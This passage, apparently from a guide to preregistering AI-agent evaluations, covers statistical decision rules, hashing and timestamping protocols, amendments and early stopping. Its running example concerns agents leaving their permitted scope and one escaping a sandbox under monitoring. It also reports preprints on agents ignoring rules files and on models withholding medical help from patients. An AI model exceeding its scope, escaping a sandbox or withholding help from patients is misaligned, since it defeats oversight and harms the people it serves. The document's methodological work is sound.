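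In a very large sample, an effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make a trivial effect significant. The evaluator's table has no row for this result because it could occur in her study only with more than about 520 runs per arm, but a larger study would need one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an unreviewed study of whether coding agents respect a rules file, counts a hypothesis as "supported" if the 95% interval excludes zero in the predicted direction and "refuted" if the interval lies inside a preset band. Under these rules as described in the paper, a hypothesis with an interval from 1 to 4 points, inside a 10-point band, would be both supported and refuted.

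The same study shows why an evaluator should check that her sample can produce every verdict. The rules file would have counted as a real control if agents had crossed a boundary at a rate within 10 points of zero, the rate under an enforced barrier. The paper concedes that 15 runs per arm could not show this. Even with no crossings in 15 runs, the Wilson interval would extend to 20%. For the logging study, with 294 runs per arm and a 30% baseline, the chances are:

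| True effect of the notice | Effect found | 10-point drop ruled out | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 82% | 13% |
| 5-point drop | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| 10-point drop | 80% | 5% | 15% |

If she also wanted to rule out a 10-point rise, she would need 360 runs per arm for an 80% chance of doing so when the notice has no effect.

### The minimum completed sample

The first row of the decision table sets a minimum completed sample, the number of valid runs below which the evaluator will draw no confirmatory conclusion. She chose 235 per arm, 80% of the planned 294. At that size, an observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 × √(0.375 / 235), or 7.8 points. If the true gap is 10 points, the threshold is 2.2 points below it, or about 0.55 standard errors, so the study has about 71% power.

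The 80% minimum does not come from statistical theory. A minimum of 90% would guarantee 76% power, and one of 70% would guarantee 65%. A batch of 234 runs per arm is also practically as informative as one of 235. Other researchers set their minimums in different units. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* issues no verdict on fewer than 20 observations. *HBEE* (2026), an unreviewed simulation with many interacting agents, counts a run as valid only if it reaches its final step with at least 9,500 recorded events.

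The evaluator still has to fix the minimum beforehand, because otherwise she can decide whether a short batch counts after seeing the results. Suppose the notice has no effect and her batch stops early. If she accepts the short batch when it is significant at the 5% level and otherwise runs a new one, her chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. A minimum also limits exaggerated effect sizes, which are common among significant results from small samples.

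This rule means she must sometimes hold back a conclusion even when the data are strong. If a batch stopped at 200 runs per arm with shares of 30% and 10%, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about 12 to 28 points, and most readers would believe that the notice works. They can still draw that conclusion themselves, because she will publish the estimate and interval. An evaluator who finds the rule too strict can register a lower minimum.

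### A p-value of 0.051

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) registered a sentence in advance for reporting a disappointing result in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, and they had to use it. Their unreviewed preprint tests whether AI agents stop using a search tool that no longer returns anything useful. The agents recognised a failing tool's results as useless at least 97% of the time, but most kept searching. The researchers then enforced a rule that once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer.

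For one model, Claude Sonnet 5, the researchers could afford only 100 questions. They registered two predictions, that the rule would raise the success rate averaged over six conditions, and that it would raise the success rate when the tool failed throughout. They committed in advance to reporting no significant gain if the first prediction failed. The average rose by 2.2 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 5.2 and a one-sided p-value of 0.051, so they reported the gain as not significant. The second prediction succeeded, with a rise of 11 points.

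Researchers are most tempted to write "marginally significant" when a result is this close to the threshold. The registered sentence prevented that, but it gives little information about the size of the effect. The interval includes both no gain and a gain of 5 points, and the rule produced significant gains of 2.6 to 9.7 points in five other models. A table like the evaluator's would probably list this result as inconclusive. A fixed verdict can also come with an explanation, as in *HBEE*, which reports the registered label and adds a note when a hypothesis failed narrowly with a reduced sample.

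Zhang and colleagues also committed to withdrawing their claim about the rule if it failed to help two of the three smallest models, which did not happen. For one test, they committed to treating results from fewer than 20 questions as descriptive. One model answered in none of the 15 qualifying cases, so its result counted only as descriptive. It would otherwise have met their prediction of under 10%, even though the Wilson interval for 0 of 15 extends to 20%. They did not deposit the plan with an outside registry, so readers have to trust their account of when they wrote it.

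### Caveats that restrict a conclusion

A committed caveat is a limitation, or a restriction on what the evaluator may conclude, that she writes into the protocol before the run. Many limitations sections contain something like this:

> Our results may not generalize to other models, and more capable agents may behave differently.

This is true of almost any evaluation and rules out nothing. The evaluator could publish it below the headline "Logging notices make AI agents safer". Her committed version could be:

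> We test one version of one agent with one wording of the notice. The title, abstract and conclusion will name that version and make no claim about other agents. If the share of jobs completed is more than 5 points lower with the notice, we will say that the agent left its scope less often and completed less work, and we will not call it safer.

A reader can check the finished report against this caveat for violations. The threshold for completed jobs will sometimes force her to use the weaker wording without good reason. If the agent completes 80% of jobs in both arms, chance alone will produce a drop of more than 5 points about 6% of the time.

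*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), an unreviewed paper with four preregistered studies, contains a much stricter caveat. The fourth study's plan makes every claim "descriptive only" if any deviation is recorded. A deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdict for that study. The rule is easy to enforce, but it treats trivial and serious deviations alike. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* would lose all its confirmatory results under this rule, partly because the researchers raised a text-length limit for a few runs that would have exceeded it. It would be better to list deviations beforehand, such as a change of model version or scorer, state which claims each one affects, and keep the strict rule for anything not on the list.

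### What an explicit rule did to AI analysts

In the unreviewed preprint *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) tested what happens when AI agents working as analysts get a rule for drawing conclusions. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, built a forecasting model, and reported whether it would beat the historical average. In 110 samples, nothing predicted the returns, so any positive conclusion was false.

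Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. Liu did not specify which test to use. In 80 other samples, one predictor did have a weak effect, and the rule changed the conclusions there too.

| Agent | False positives without the rule | With the rule | Real effects detected without the rule | With the rule |
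|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

A stricter standard inevitably detects fewer real effects, but Sol and Terra missed more than they had to. A conventional test set to give 1% false positives would have detected about 25% of the real effects, compared with 6% for Sol and 15% for Terra. Opus's loss was roughly what its lower false-positive rate would imply. Naming a 5% level therefore did not produce a 5% error rate, and the true rate for Opus could be as high as 8%.

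The experiment is good evidence that these agents' false positives depended heavily on an unstated standard for drawing conclusions, since the agents had the same data and the same freedom to search in both conditions. It is much weaker evidence about human evaluators. Liu tested no people, and language models are trained to follow instructions, whereas a researcher who has spent months on a project may want a positive result and can find reasons to ignore a rule she wrote. The agents' rule also came from someone else, and Liu did not test whether registering it publicly would have any further effect. The experiment is a reason to run a similar trial with people, and a reminder that a strict standard needs a sample large enough to meet it.

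If an evaluator asks an AI agent to analyse her results, its conclusions may depend on what it has been told to expect. In a separate experiment, Liu told agents either that earlier research had found a real signal or that a real signal was very unlikely. On the same samples, Opus reached a positive conclusion 61% of the time after the first statement and 32% after the second. An agent that has read a protocol predicting that the notice will work may be similarly inclined to find that it does. The evaluator should have the agent run the registered script and apply the decision table, without asking for its own verdict.

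## Freezing the protocol with a hash and a timestamp

The decision table and the caveats restrict the evaluator only if readers can tell that she wrote them before the batch and hasn't changed them since. The simplest way to show both is to publish the protocol in a registry before launching the batch. But she may want to wait, because the protocol includes her test tasks, which could end up in a model's training data, and some files may be confidential. With a hash and a timestamp, she can freeze the protocol now and publish it later.

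### What SHA-256 does

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, and any change gives a completely different one. The hash of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba. If a text editor adds a line break after the word, the hash begins with 5891b5b5.

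Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to calculate a file from its hash. The evaluator can therefore publish the hash without revealing the protocol, and she can't later substitute a different protocol that matches it. But the hash doesn't show when it was made, so she could write the protocol after the batch, hash it and claim she had done so months earlier. To rule this out, she needs a timestamp, which is evidence from an independent party that the hash existed at a given time.

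### Freezing the logging study

For the logging study, the procedure would be:

1. She puts everything that could affect the result into one folder: the protocol, both prompts, the task list, the rule for assigning tasks to arms, the scorer, the analysis script and a list of the exact software versions.
2. She fills in every placeholder, tests the scorer and the analysis on invented outputs, and stops editing.
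3. She hashes each file, saves the hashes in a list called a manifest, and hashes the manifest. Changing one byte of the scorer would change its line in the manifest and therefore the manifest's hash, so this one hash covers the whole folder.
4. She obtains a timestamp for the manifest's hash and waits for confirmation before launching the first run.
5. She stores the folder and the proof of the timestamp in at least two places. Nobody can restore a lost file from its hash.
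6. When she reports the results, she releases the folder and the proof. A reader recomputes the hashes with a standard command such as `sha256sum`, compares them with the manifest and checks the timestamp.

A researcher who hashes only the protocol could still change the scorer after seeing the results, without changing the hash. Hashing the whole study folder covers both, but a hosted model isn't stored in that folder, so the hash covers only the model's name.

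Panossian, whose trial compared programs built from differently written theories, followed much the same procedure. Panossian published the sealed protocol's length (101,629 bytes), its hash, and the commands for recomputing both on Linux or Windows. Two independent systems timestamped the protocol before the random assignment.

### Who has to be trusted about the date

Evaluators can use several kinds of dated record, which differ mainly in who would have to be dishonest or careless for the date to be wrong.

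| Record | Whom readers must trust | Practical points |
|---|---|---|
| Commit in a private git repository | The evaluator | Free and instant, but she can give it any date |
| AsPredicted | The registry's staff | Stores the answers to a short form |
| OSF | The registry's staff | Stores the plan and attached files, and can keep them private for up to four years |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The timestamping authority | Takes seconds, but covers only a hash |
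| Transparency log | The log's operator, whom outsiders can check | Makes it hard to remove or backdate an entry unnoticed |
| Blockchain timestamp | No single organization | Usually takes a few hours, and the date is accurate to within about two hours |

Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, gives each saved version, or commit, a date and an identifier. The identifier is a hash of the files, the date and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old commit changes the identifier of every later one. The date doesn't prove when a commit was made, because git takes it from the evaluator's own computer and also accepts any date she types. In June she can make a commit dated March, or rebuild the whole history since March with new identifiers and whatever dates she likes. The rebuilt history will look genuine to anyone who hasn't kept an identifier from the original.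 Publishing the repository before the batch helps, because other people and the hosting company then have copies.

Two unreviewed preprints relied on private dates and acknowledge the limits of doing so. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), which describes a model that turns questions into database queries, the researchers hashed their plans but kept them in a private repository, and they describe the commit times as their own records. For one experiment, the first commit of the plan also contained the results. For two others, the first results came three and five minutes after the plans. The researchers intend to use an outside registry in future. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists 16 plans with their hashes and file times, and acknowledges that depositing a document now cannot prove when it was written. The session logs offer some support,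 since the first session to put one of the study's claims to a model began nine minutes after the first plan, but these logs also come from the researchers' own computer.

RFC 3161 is an internet standard for timestamps. The evaluator sends her hash to a timestamping authority, usually a company, which adds the current time and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the authority's public certificate. The date could be false only if the authority was dishonest, its clock was wrong or someone stole its key.

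A transparency log is a public list to which the operator may only add entries. Software developers use one called Rekor to record signatures. The operator regularly publishes a single hash that depends on every entry so far. If the operator later removed an entry or inserted a backdated one, the new hash would be inconsistent with the earlier ones, and anyone who had saved those could prove it. This protection works only if someone other than the operator saves the hashes.

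OpenTimestamps is a free service that combines many people's hashes into one and puts that hash into a Bitcoin transaction. Each block of transactions depends on the previous one and takes an enormous amount of computation to produce, so backdating an entry would mean redoing the computation for every block since. The evaluator doesn't need an account, and only the hash leaves her computer.

If she starts before the Bitcoin block arrives, the timestamp may not prove that her plan came before the results. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, used Bitcoin to timestamp the plan for each step of its work. For three steps, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the researchers' own logs show that those plans came first. An RFC 3161 timestamp would have taken seconds. An evaluator can easily get both kinds, as Panossian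 did.

A new OSF registration takes effect when every administrator of the project approves it, or after 48 hours if nobody cancels it, according to the documentation for reproducible-science's *prereg*, a free program for freezing plans. If someone cancels the registration, OSF deletes it. An evaluator who launches the study during those 48 hours could therefore look at early results and cancel the registration if she dislikes them, which she can't do if she waits for approval before launching.

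For most evaluators, an OSF registration with the whole folder attached is the best choice, because readers get the plan itself and the evaluator can't lose it. If she needs to keep the plan private, she can register a hash of it on OSF instead. For the unreviewed preprint *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of how researchers test anomaly detectors, the researchers registered hashes of their study files on OSF at four points over about two and a half days and kept the registrations private until the paper appeared. Readers can now check the released plan against the hash that OSF recorded on the first day, but the timing of events between registrations still depends on private records.

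### Why an honest file fails the check

A hash check fails after any change to the bytes, however harmless. Line endings are a common cause. They are one byte on Linux and Mac systems and traditionally two on Windows. Git can convert between them when someone downloads a repository, so a reader may get a file with identical text but a different hash. reproducible-science's program prevents this by adding a rule that stops git from converting the frozen files. Hashing a single archive file of the folder also works. Word-processor files are a poor choice for a protocol because saving one again can change its bytes even if the text stays the same.

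Redacting names for peer review causes the same problem. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models drift from their usual assistant persona during long coding sessions, and reported the results in *CONTEXTECHO*, an unreviewed preprint. They copied the context from various points in real sessions, asked questions such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. For 17 of 23 models, answers after the real session scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0–3 scale.

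Ding and colleagues supplied 15 preregistration documents with a list of hashes. In the anonymized copies for reviewers, a placeholder replaced the author line in six documents, so those six fail the hash check and the other nine pass. All 15 originals pass. A reviewer who sees six failures can't tell from the hashes whether someone removed a name or rewrote a hypothesis. The simplest solution is to put names in a separate file from the protocol. Ding and colleagues also point out that the hashes don't show that the plans preceded the data. For that, they rely on dates they entered in the documents themselves.

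Filling in a blank also breaks the match. One of the *LuthorSQL* plans had a placeholder for details of the run, which the researchers later filled in, so the stored hash now matches only the first committed version. They could have put the details in a new file. Panossian left the sealed protocol unchanged, and it still describes the study as not yet carried out, because correcting that would have broken the match.

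A file can't contain a hash of its full contents, because adding the hash changes the file and therefore the hash. In the unreviewed preprint *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) put the hash of each preregistration file in that file's header, and automatic checks recalculated it whenever someone changed the repository. This can work only if the calculation leaves out the line with the hash, and readers need to know exactly what it leaves out. Earlier versions of *prereg* also wrote the hash into the plan, but the current one keeps it in a separate record.

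Zhang's claim that this system makes quietly relaxing the criteria impossible, rather than merely discouraged, is too strong. The checks catch someone who edits the criteria but forgets to update the hash. If someone updates both, the checks pass, and the change is visible only in the git history, which its owner can rewrite. An external timestamp would close this loophole.

### Keeping a short plan secret

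A file may be easy to guess and check against its hash, even though calculating the file from the hash is impractical. If the evaluator publishes the hash of the sentence "The notice lowers the share", anyone can hash a few likely sentences and look for a match. A long protocol is no safer if readers know everything in it except one number, such as a pass mark between 1 and 100.

Bricman (2023) faced this problem in *Hashmarks*, which proposes a way to publish tests of dangerous knowledge without their answers. Test developers would release each question with a hash of the correct answer, so that others could check a model's answers without learning the right ones. The hash would not hide a yes-or-no answer, since an attacker needs only two guesses. Bricman therefore recommends obscure answers and a deliberately slow hash function, which could take about a minute per guess on one core of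 an ordinary computer. Even then, trying a list of 1,000 common chemicals would take less than 17 hours. He also adds the question to each answer before hashing, which stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes for all questions, but not from guessing the answer to a particular one.

An evaluator who keeps her plan secret has an easier task, because nobody needs to check it until she reveals it. Before hashing the folder, she can add a file containing a long random number. Nobody can then test a guess about the protocol without also guessing the number, which is infeasible if it has 256 random bits. She must keep the number safe and secret until she publishes the plan, then release it with the other files, because nobody can verify the plan against the hash without it.

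### Whether a run came first

A timestamp gives the latest date on which the evaluator could have written the protocol. It doesn't show when work began, as the documentation for *prereg* notes, so she could already have run the experiment by then.

She can, however, make it harder to pass off old runs as new ones. Some organizations, including NIST, run randomness beacons, which publish a new random number at regular intervals. In the protocol, she could name a future beacon value that will decide which tasks she uses and which arm each one goes into. Nobody can know that selection when she obtains the timestamp, so to have the outputs ready in advance, she would have to run every task in both arms. With 5,000 tasks in the pool, that would be 10,000 runs, or $20,000 at the $2 per run she expects to pay. She could still have done a smaller pilot in private.

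Preregistering for the next model, as Thomas and colleagues propose, gives stronger protection because only the provider and testers with early access can have run a model before its release. The protocol should disclose any such access. The evaluator has to define the eligible models precisely enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers. The plan should also say what happens if a new family appears. Their own plan, registered on 25 March 2026, covered mid-tier conversational models from four providers, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later.

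Their evidence that the method blocks p-hacking is less convincing than their reasoning. The earlier calculation showed that false effects on the food-diary task failed to recur about as often as expected from noise alone.

The results differ on the other task, spotting AI-written peer reviews, where only about 12% of usable combinations of model and configuration produced a false effect. If results on one model had no bearing on the next, about 88% of false effects would not have recurred, but only 17 of 23 (74%) failed to recur. This is only weak evidence that some ways of manipulating one model carry over to its successor, which is the main possibility the proposal has to rule out. The numbers are small, and several of the recurring cases involve near-identical configurations.

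The preregistered trial, in which 6 of 7 false effects failed to recur, can't settle the matter. Six of the seven were on the diary task, where Grok 4.20 produced a false effect with three of the 11 configurations. If those three were unrelated to the earlier results, we would expect one or two of the six to recur, and one did. All seven came from GPT 5.4, which was not on the registered list of pilot models, as Thomas and colleagues disclose in a footnote. Adding it did not make the result look better, since starting from GPT 5.3 Chat, released two days earlier, gives five false effects, none of which recurred.

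Waiting for the next model does not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues inserted effects into the diary data, a measurement on the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement on the same model.

### One plan out of many

A valid hash doesn't show how many other plans the evaluator has frozen. She could timestamp one protocol predicting that the notice lowers the share and another predicting that it raises it, then publish whichever turned out right. She could also freeze a separate plan for each of 20 wordings and run them all. Even if no wording had any effect, she would probably get at least one significant result, and she could reveal only the plan for that result, which would pass every check.

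Waiting for the next model doesn't prevent this either. Four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues registered their plan produced a false effect with at least one of their 11 configurations. A researcher who had privately registered all 11 would often have found a false effect to report. Thomas and colleagues reply that this problem affects all preregistration and that registries limit it. AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical plans, and OSF makes every registration public when its embargo ends.

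Timestamps for bare hashes have no such safeguards, because the service receives only the hash and may not identify the sender. An evaluator who relies on them should also post each hash in one public place under her own name, numbered in order, and explain every plan she doesn't report. This won't stop someone from keeping a second, anonymous set of hashes, but it lets an honest evaluator give readers a complete list.

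Zhang's study shows why readers need the full list even when nobody is hiding anything. Zhang froze a new version of the plan with its own hash whenever the old one proved flawed. In the original round for one of the study's imaginary worlds, GPT-5.5 failed the criteria for a well-organized set of rules in every trial. Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, and the overall pass rate on those criteria doubled. The main results for two of the three worlds come from rounds with the longer prompt. Zhang discloses this, but a reader who checked only the final plan's hash would not learn that the shorter prompt had done worse.

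### Whether the run followed the plan

An evaluator can hash and timestamp a protocol correctly and then run something else. To show that she followed the protocol, she also needs a record of what the software did.

Bronder (2026) built this record into the study logs for *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, an unreviewed preprint. The study tested how the design of an honesty evaluation changes its results. A language model played a text adventure and then had to declare its quest complete, impossible or not yet decidable, and the game software held the correct answer. Telling the model in one sentence what would count as winning reduced false verdicts from 18 of 59 games to none of 58.

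Each log records the identifier of the git commit that the software was running and whether the files differed from that commit. For the second of three series, Bronder committed the decision rules 18 seconds before starting the main run. The log lists that commit and shows no uncommitted changes, so a reader can retrieve the rules and code recorded as in use. The evidence is weaker for the first series, because Bronder drafted its rules while the run was under way, though before reading any results. It is also weaker for the run in which no verdict was false, because that run's log shows uncommitted changes. Bronder thinks the changes were most likely in a script for reading the results, but the log doesn't show what they were.

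A dishonest evaluator could fake the order of events by keeping real outputs from an earlier run and editing the commit identifier and dates in the log. Bronder argues that faking the order would require fabricating hours of logs with millions of tokens, but that is true only for someone who invents the outputs. Bronder's hashes show that nobody has changed the logs since their release, but they can't rule out earlier edits. A better safeguard would be to timestamp each log as soon as the run ends, or to have someone else run the software. Bronder adopted external timestamps for the third series.

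PRML, an open-source tool for freezing evaluation criteria, has the same gap. Its developer acknowledges that it has no standard way to tie the criteria to evidence from the run that later met or missed them, and calls this the tool's main remaining technical gap. The evaluator fills in nine fields, and the software writes them in a standard format so that the same entries always produce the same bytes. It then hashes the file and obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp, which shows that the criteria existed at a certain time.

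Evaluators can also record when they look at the data. In *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), an unreviewed study of AI systems that predict how an environment responds to actions, the researchers filed five OSF registrations and used hashes to tie every analysis to particular files. Before each access to real outcome data, they created a one-time marker and a log entry. Such a log can reveal an honest mistake, such as running an analysis before registering it, but not a look at the data that someone chose not to record.

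### Whether the plan was good

A hash and timestamp can verify that a plan was fixed in advance, but not that it was a good plan. Zhang asked three leading models to work out the rules of unfamiliar physical worlds from plain descriptions, including one world where every measurable quantity shrank by 1% per second. The prompts, criteria and grading scripts were all fixed in advance. The models were not allowed to use certain physics terms, and two other language models judged their answers. One judge repeatedly reported forbidden words that did not appear in the answer, or flagged words that were not on the list. The judges disagreed about content in 18 cases, and this judge's verdict was wrong in one of these ways in 16 of them.

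The hash of the plan was valid throughout. Zhang caught the errors because the plan also required a second judge, and a human review whenever the judges disagreed in more than 25% of cases. They disagreed that often in all three worlds. The sample was small, with five trials for each of three models in each world. In two of the worlds, 6 of 15 trials passed. Even if the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the pass rate would run from about 20% to 64%.

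## Changes to the plan and batches that stop early

The evaluator wrote in her stopping rule that if the provider's service fails, she will pause and then continue in the same order, but she didn't cover runs that are in progress when it fails. When the service does fail, she has to choose a rule for them. She records it in an amendment, a dated change that leaves the original protocol as it was. If she edited the frozen protocol instead, its hash would no longer match and readers couldn't see what she had changed.

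### Amending a frozen protocol

An amendment goes in a new, numbered file. The evaluator states the old rule, the new rule, the reason and which outputs anyone has seen. She then hashes and timestamps the file before launching any run it affects. Hers could read:

> **Amendment 1, 14 May.** The provider's service failed at 02:10, after 160 runs had started. The protocol has no rule for runs in progress during an outage. We will keep the 120 runs that started at least one hour before the failure, because our one-hour time limit means they had all ended by then. We will repeat the other 40, including the 23 that finished, and keep both records. We have seen the total cost and the number of runs that started, finished or failed to start. Nobody has run the scorer or read a transcript.

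The last two sentences do most to make the change credible, because someone who has seen no outcomes can't know which result a new rule will favour. "We had not looked at the results" would be too vague, because some results reveal more than others. The number of finished runs reveals almost nothing, and the share of runs that left scope, pooled across both arms, reveals the baseline. Only the separate shares for each arm reveal the effect. *What Does a Harness Repair?* records what the researchers had seen when they made each change, from "no outputs" and "counts only" to "all aggregates", meaning every summary result.

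They also decided in advance that a change could not alter any request to a model, the parsing, the scoring or the order of calls. Each change needed a written note and a dry run that reproduced the recorded hashes. Anything larger required a new registration.

The researchers made two exceptions in the first study. After seeing the results, they decided how to read an incomplete rule that determined a descriptive label. They also waived a stopping rule for one stage, in which they deliberately added known defects to their test software. One defect sent the model the correct answer along with the question. An automatic check that the model's reasoning mode was off then failed and halted the run, as registered. The researchers had not foreseen that the defect could trigger the check, so they let the check record failures without stopping the run, and repeated the run from the beginning. At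 that point they had seen only counts. The repeat reproduced all 3,700 calls of the halted attempt exactly, so they could not have gained a better result by rerunning it. They kept and disclosed the halted attempt but analysed only the repeat.

Researchers who change the plan after seeing results should report the date of the change and the results from before and after it. In another unreviewed preprint, *When the harness decides success* (2026), two hypotheses first got the label "inconclusive". The researchers then raised the limit on the number of steps in a statistical fit from 100 to 1,000 and relaxed one of the checks. They reported the labels from before and after these changes, so readers can see their effect.

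### Recording deviations

A deviation is any difference between what the protocol said and what the evaluator did, including one that she announced in an amendment. She lists them all in a table in the final report. For the outage, the entry would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned | Continue in the same order after an outage |
| Done | Repeated the 40 runs that had started less than an hour before the failure |
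| Date and reason | 14 May; no rule for runs in progress |
| Outputs seen | Cost and counts of runs, but no outcomes |
| Effect on the results | Main result with the repeats and, for comparison, with the 23 original runs that had finished |

In the unreviewed preprint *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested whether language models withhold medical help from patients that they would give to doctors. A table lists the registered test for each of eight hypotheses, the test as run and any difference between them. The first hypothesis was that every model leaves out important information. Gringras had registered an analysis that averaged the scores for each medical scenario and excluded blank responses, but instead analysed individual responses and gave blank ones the worst score. All six models met the criterion in that analysis, but only five did in the registered one, where GPT-5.2 had a p-value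 of 0.08.

Other entries in the table weaken the study more. Gringras had planned to score all 3,600 responses in the main study in detail and to exclude pilot data. But only 245 of the 785 detailed scores were for responses in the main study. The other 540 came from a pilot, which may have suggested some of the hypotheses. The p-value of 0.003 for the main finding, that patients got less help than doctors, comes from a test across models that Gringras added to the plan. In the registered tests of individual models, three of five showed the effect after correction for multiple tests. Gringras also never ran a registered check of the detailed scores against physicians' judgements. The table makes all of this easy to find, but it doesn't give the date of each change or the outputs seen by then. Readers can't tell whether Gringras already knew, when choosing how to score blank responses, that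 the choice would decide the result for GPT-5.2.

Some deviations do little harm. In the unreviewed preprint *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) studied how often customer-service agents "collapse" into a string of nearly empty replies, and whether the simulated customer's language affects this. One planned arm used an agent from a different company. It collapsed in none of 120 pilot episodes, so Chen dropped it under a preregistered rule. The true rate is probably below about 3%, which leaves almost no room for a change of language to lower it. Dropping the arm did not bias the estimate for the remaining agent, but it meant Chen could no longer show that the effect held for another company's model. Chen could have argued that following the registered rule was no deviation, but listed it anyway, so readers can see that the final design was smaller than the planned one.

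Chen also planned to have a second language model check 200 collapsed episodes, but the archive held only 106, so the model checked them all. Using every available case means that none could be picked for being favourable, and the only drawback is less precision. Chen could have avoided the deviation by counting the episodes before fixing the number.

The evaluator should decide how serious a deviation is when she records it. In the fourth study of *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the researchers disclosed before the final stage that they had not filed some hashes as registered, but they did not class this as a deviation. An outside reviewer did, after the researchers had read the results and five of the study's 12 claims had met their criteria. Under the researchers' own strict rule, every claim in the study became descriptive, although all 8,426 numbers in the analysis stayed the same. Choosing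 the stricter label weakened the paper, but readers would have had good reason to question the lenient one.

### How the reason for stopping affects the estimate

Suppose the logging batch stops after 120 usable runs, with 60 in each arm instead of 294. That is well below the registered minimum of 235, so she will draw no confirmatory conclusion. A batch of this size would detect a 10-point drop only about 24% of the time, and the 95% interval will extend about 15 points either way. The estimate may also be biased, depending on why the batch stopped.

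If a batch stops early because the money runs out or the provider withdraws the model, the estimated gap between the arms is imprecise but practically unbiased. These events have little to do with which arm is doing better, and because the tasks run in random order and runs in progress can finish, the completed runs are a fair sample of the planned ones.

Stopping because of the results does bias the estimate. Suppose the notice really lowers the share by 10 points, and the evaluator checks the results after 60 runs per arm and stops because the p-value is below 0.05. The observed drop must then be at least 15.5 points, and it would average about 20, twice the true effect. If she instead stops because the share is no lower with the notice, the average result would be a rise of about 4 points. In both cases, her decision to stop based on the results causes the bias, even if all 120 runs are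 sound.

An outage unrelated to the results can still bias them by removing long runs more often than short ones. Suppose the software launches 60 runs in each arm at once, half on short tasks and half on long ones. Without the notice, the agent leaves scope in 10% of short runs and 50% of long ones, or 30% overall. If the service fails half an hour after launch, when all 30 short runs but only 10 of the long ones in each arm have finished, the expected share among finished runs without the notice is 20%. If the notice reduces both rates by a third, the expected share in that arm is 13%, and the expected gap between the arms shrinks from 10 points to 7.

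The outage could also create a gap when the notice has no effect on scope. For example, if the notice slows the agent down so that only five long runs finish in that arm, the expected share there is 16%, against 20% without the notice.

This is why the evaluator's amendment goes by when each run started, regardless of whether it finished. Every run that started at least an hour before the failure had time to end, however long it took. If she kept the 23 later runs that finished and repeated only the 17 that did not, she would favour quick runs, because a slow run that was cut off could be replaced by a quick one.

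A token limit can have the same effect as an outage. In Gringras's main study, GPT-5.2 gave blank responses to 73 of the 220 questions framed as coming from a doctor and to none of the 220 framed as coming from a patient. All but one of the blank responses had used the full 2,048 tokens allowed. In the detailed scores, where higher numbers mean that a response left out more, answers to patients were 0.41 points worse than answers to doctors with the blank responses excluded, and 0.52 points better with them counted as the worst possible answer. Excluding them matches the registered plan, but it compares nearly all of the answers to patients with only those answers to doctors that fit within the limit.

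A usage quota can also leave particular tasks without responses. Seven scenarios had no GPT-5.2 response at the time of detailed scoring because requests had failed after reaching the quota. All seven are near the end of the benchmark's numbering, and six belong to a group of eight about unequal access to care. This pattern suggests that the requests ran in numerical order. If so, a random order would have spread the missing responses across the benchmark.

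A safety stop depends on the outcome by design. If an escape from the sandbox ends the batch, the run that escaped is certain to have left scope, whereas a run would ordinarily have a 30% chance of doing so. In an arm of 60 runs, this raises the share that left scope by at most about 1.2 points. The monitor also halts every other run, some of which might have left scope later, so she should again keep only the runs that started at least an hour before the stop, plus the one that escaped.

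### When the scorer is wrong

A faulty scorer can bias an estimate far more than a short batch, but the evaluator can often correct the scores without new runs. Chen's study used a benchmark that compares the database an agent leaves behind with the one a correct solution would produce. To make the comparison, the scoring function put the correct solution into the database and never removed it. Chen's software scored each episode after it had ended, so it compared the correct solution with itself, and an agent that did nothing except say goodbye could pass.

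Chen replayed every saved command on a clean database. The number of episodes that passed this comparison fell from 4,194 to 2,883 out of 4,320, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered the agents' success rates by 24 to 34 percentage points. The agent that had ranked first dropped to third, about 9 points behind the new leader. Chen published the old and corrected labels side by side.

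The logging study's evaluator can do the same, since her scorer works from saved logs. She should correct the script, rescore every run in both arms and report the results under both versions. A test on invented outputs could have exposed the bug without showing her the effect. But if she went looking for a bug because the gap between the arms seemed too small, she might not have looked had it been large. A colleague can reduce this risk by checking the correction on logs with the arm labels removed.

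Rescoring cannot fix runs that used the wrong prompt or a broken sandbox, because the model produced those outputs under different conditions from the ones planned. The evaluator has to collect new outputs.

### Resume, restart, treat as a pilot or close

The evaluator can now resume the batch and analyse all its runs together, or restart with a full set of new runs and exclude the old ones. She can also treat the old runs as a pilot for a new design, or close the study and report what she has. Her choice depends on whether anyone saw outcomes, whether the model or scorer changed, and whether the protocol covers the event.

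| Why the batch stopped | Outcomes seen? | What changed? | Covered by the protocol? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | No | Nothing | Yes, collection ends | Close |
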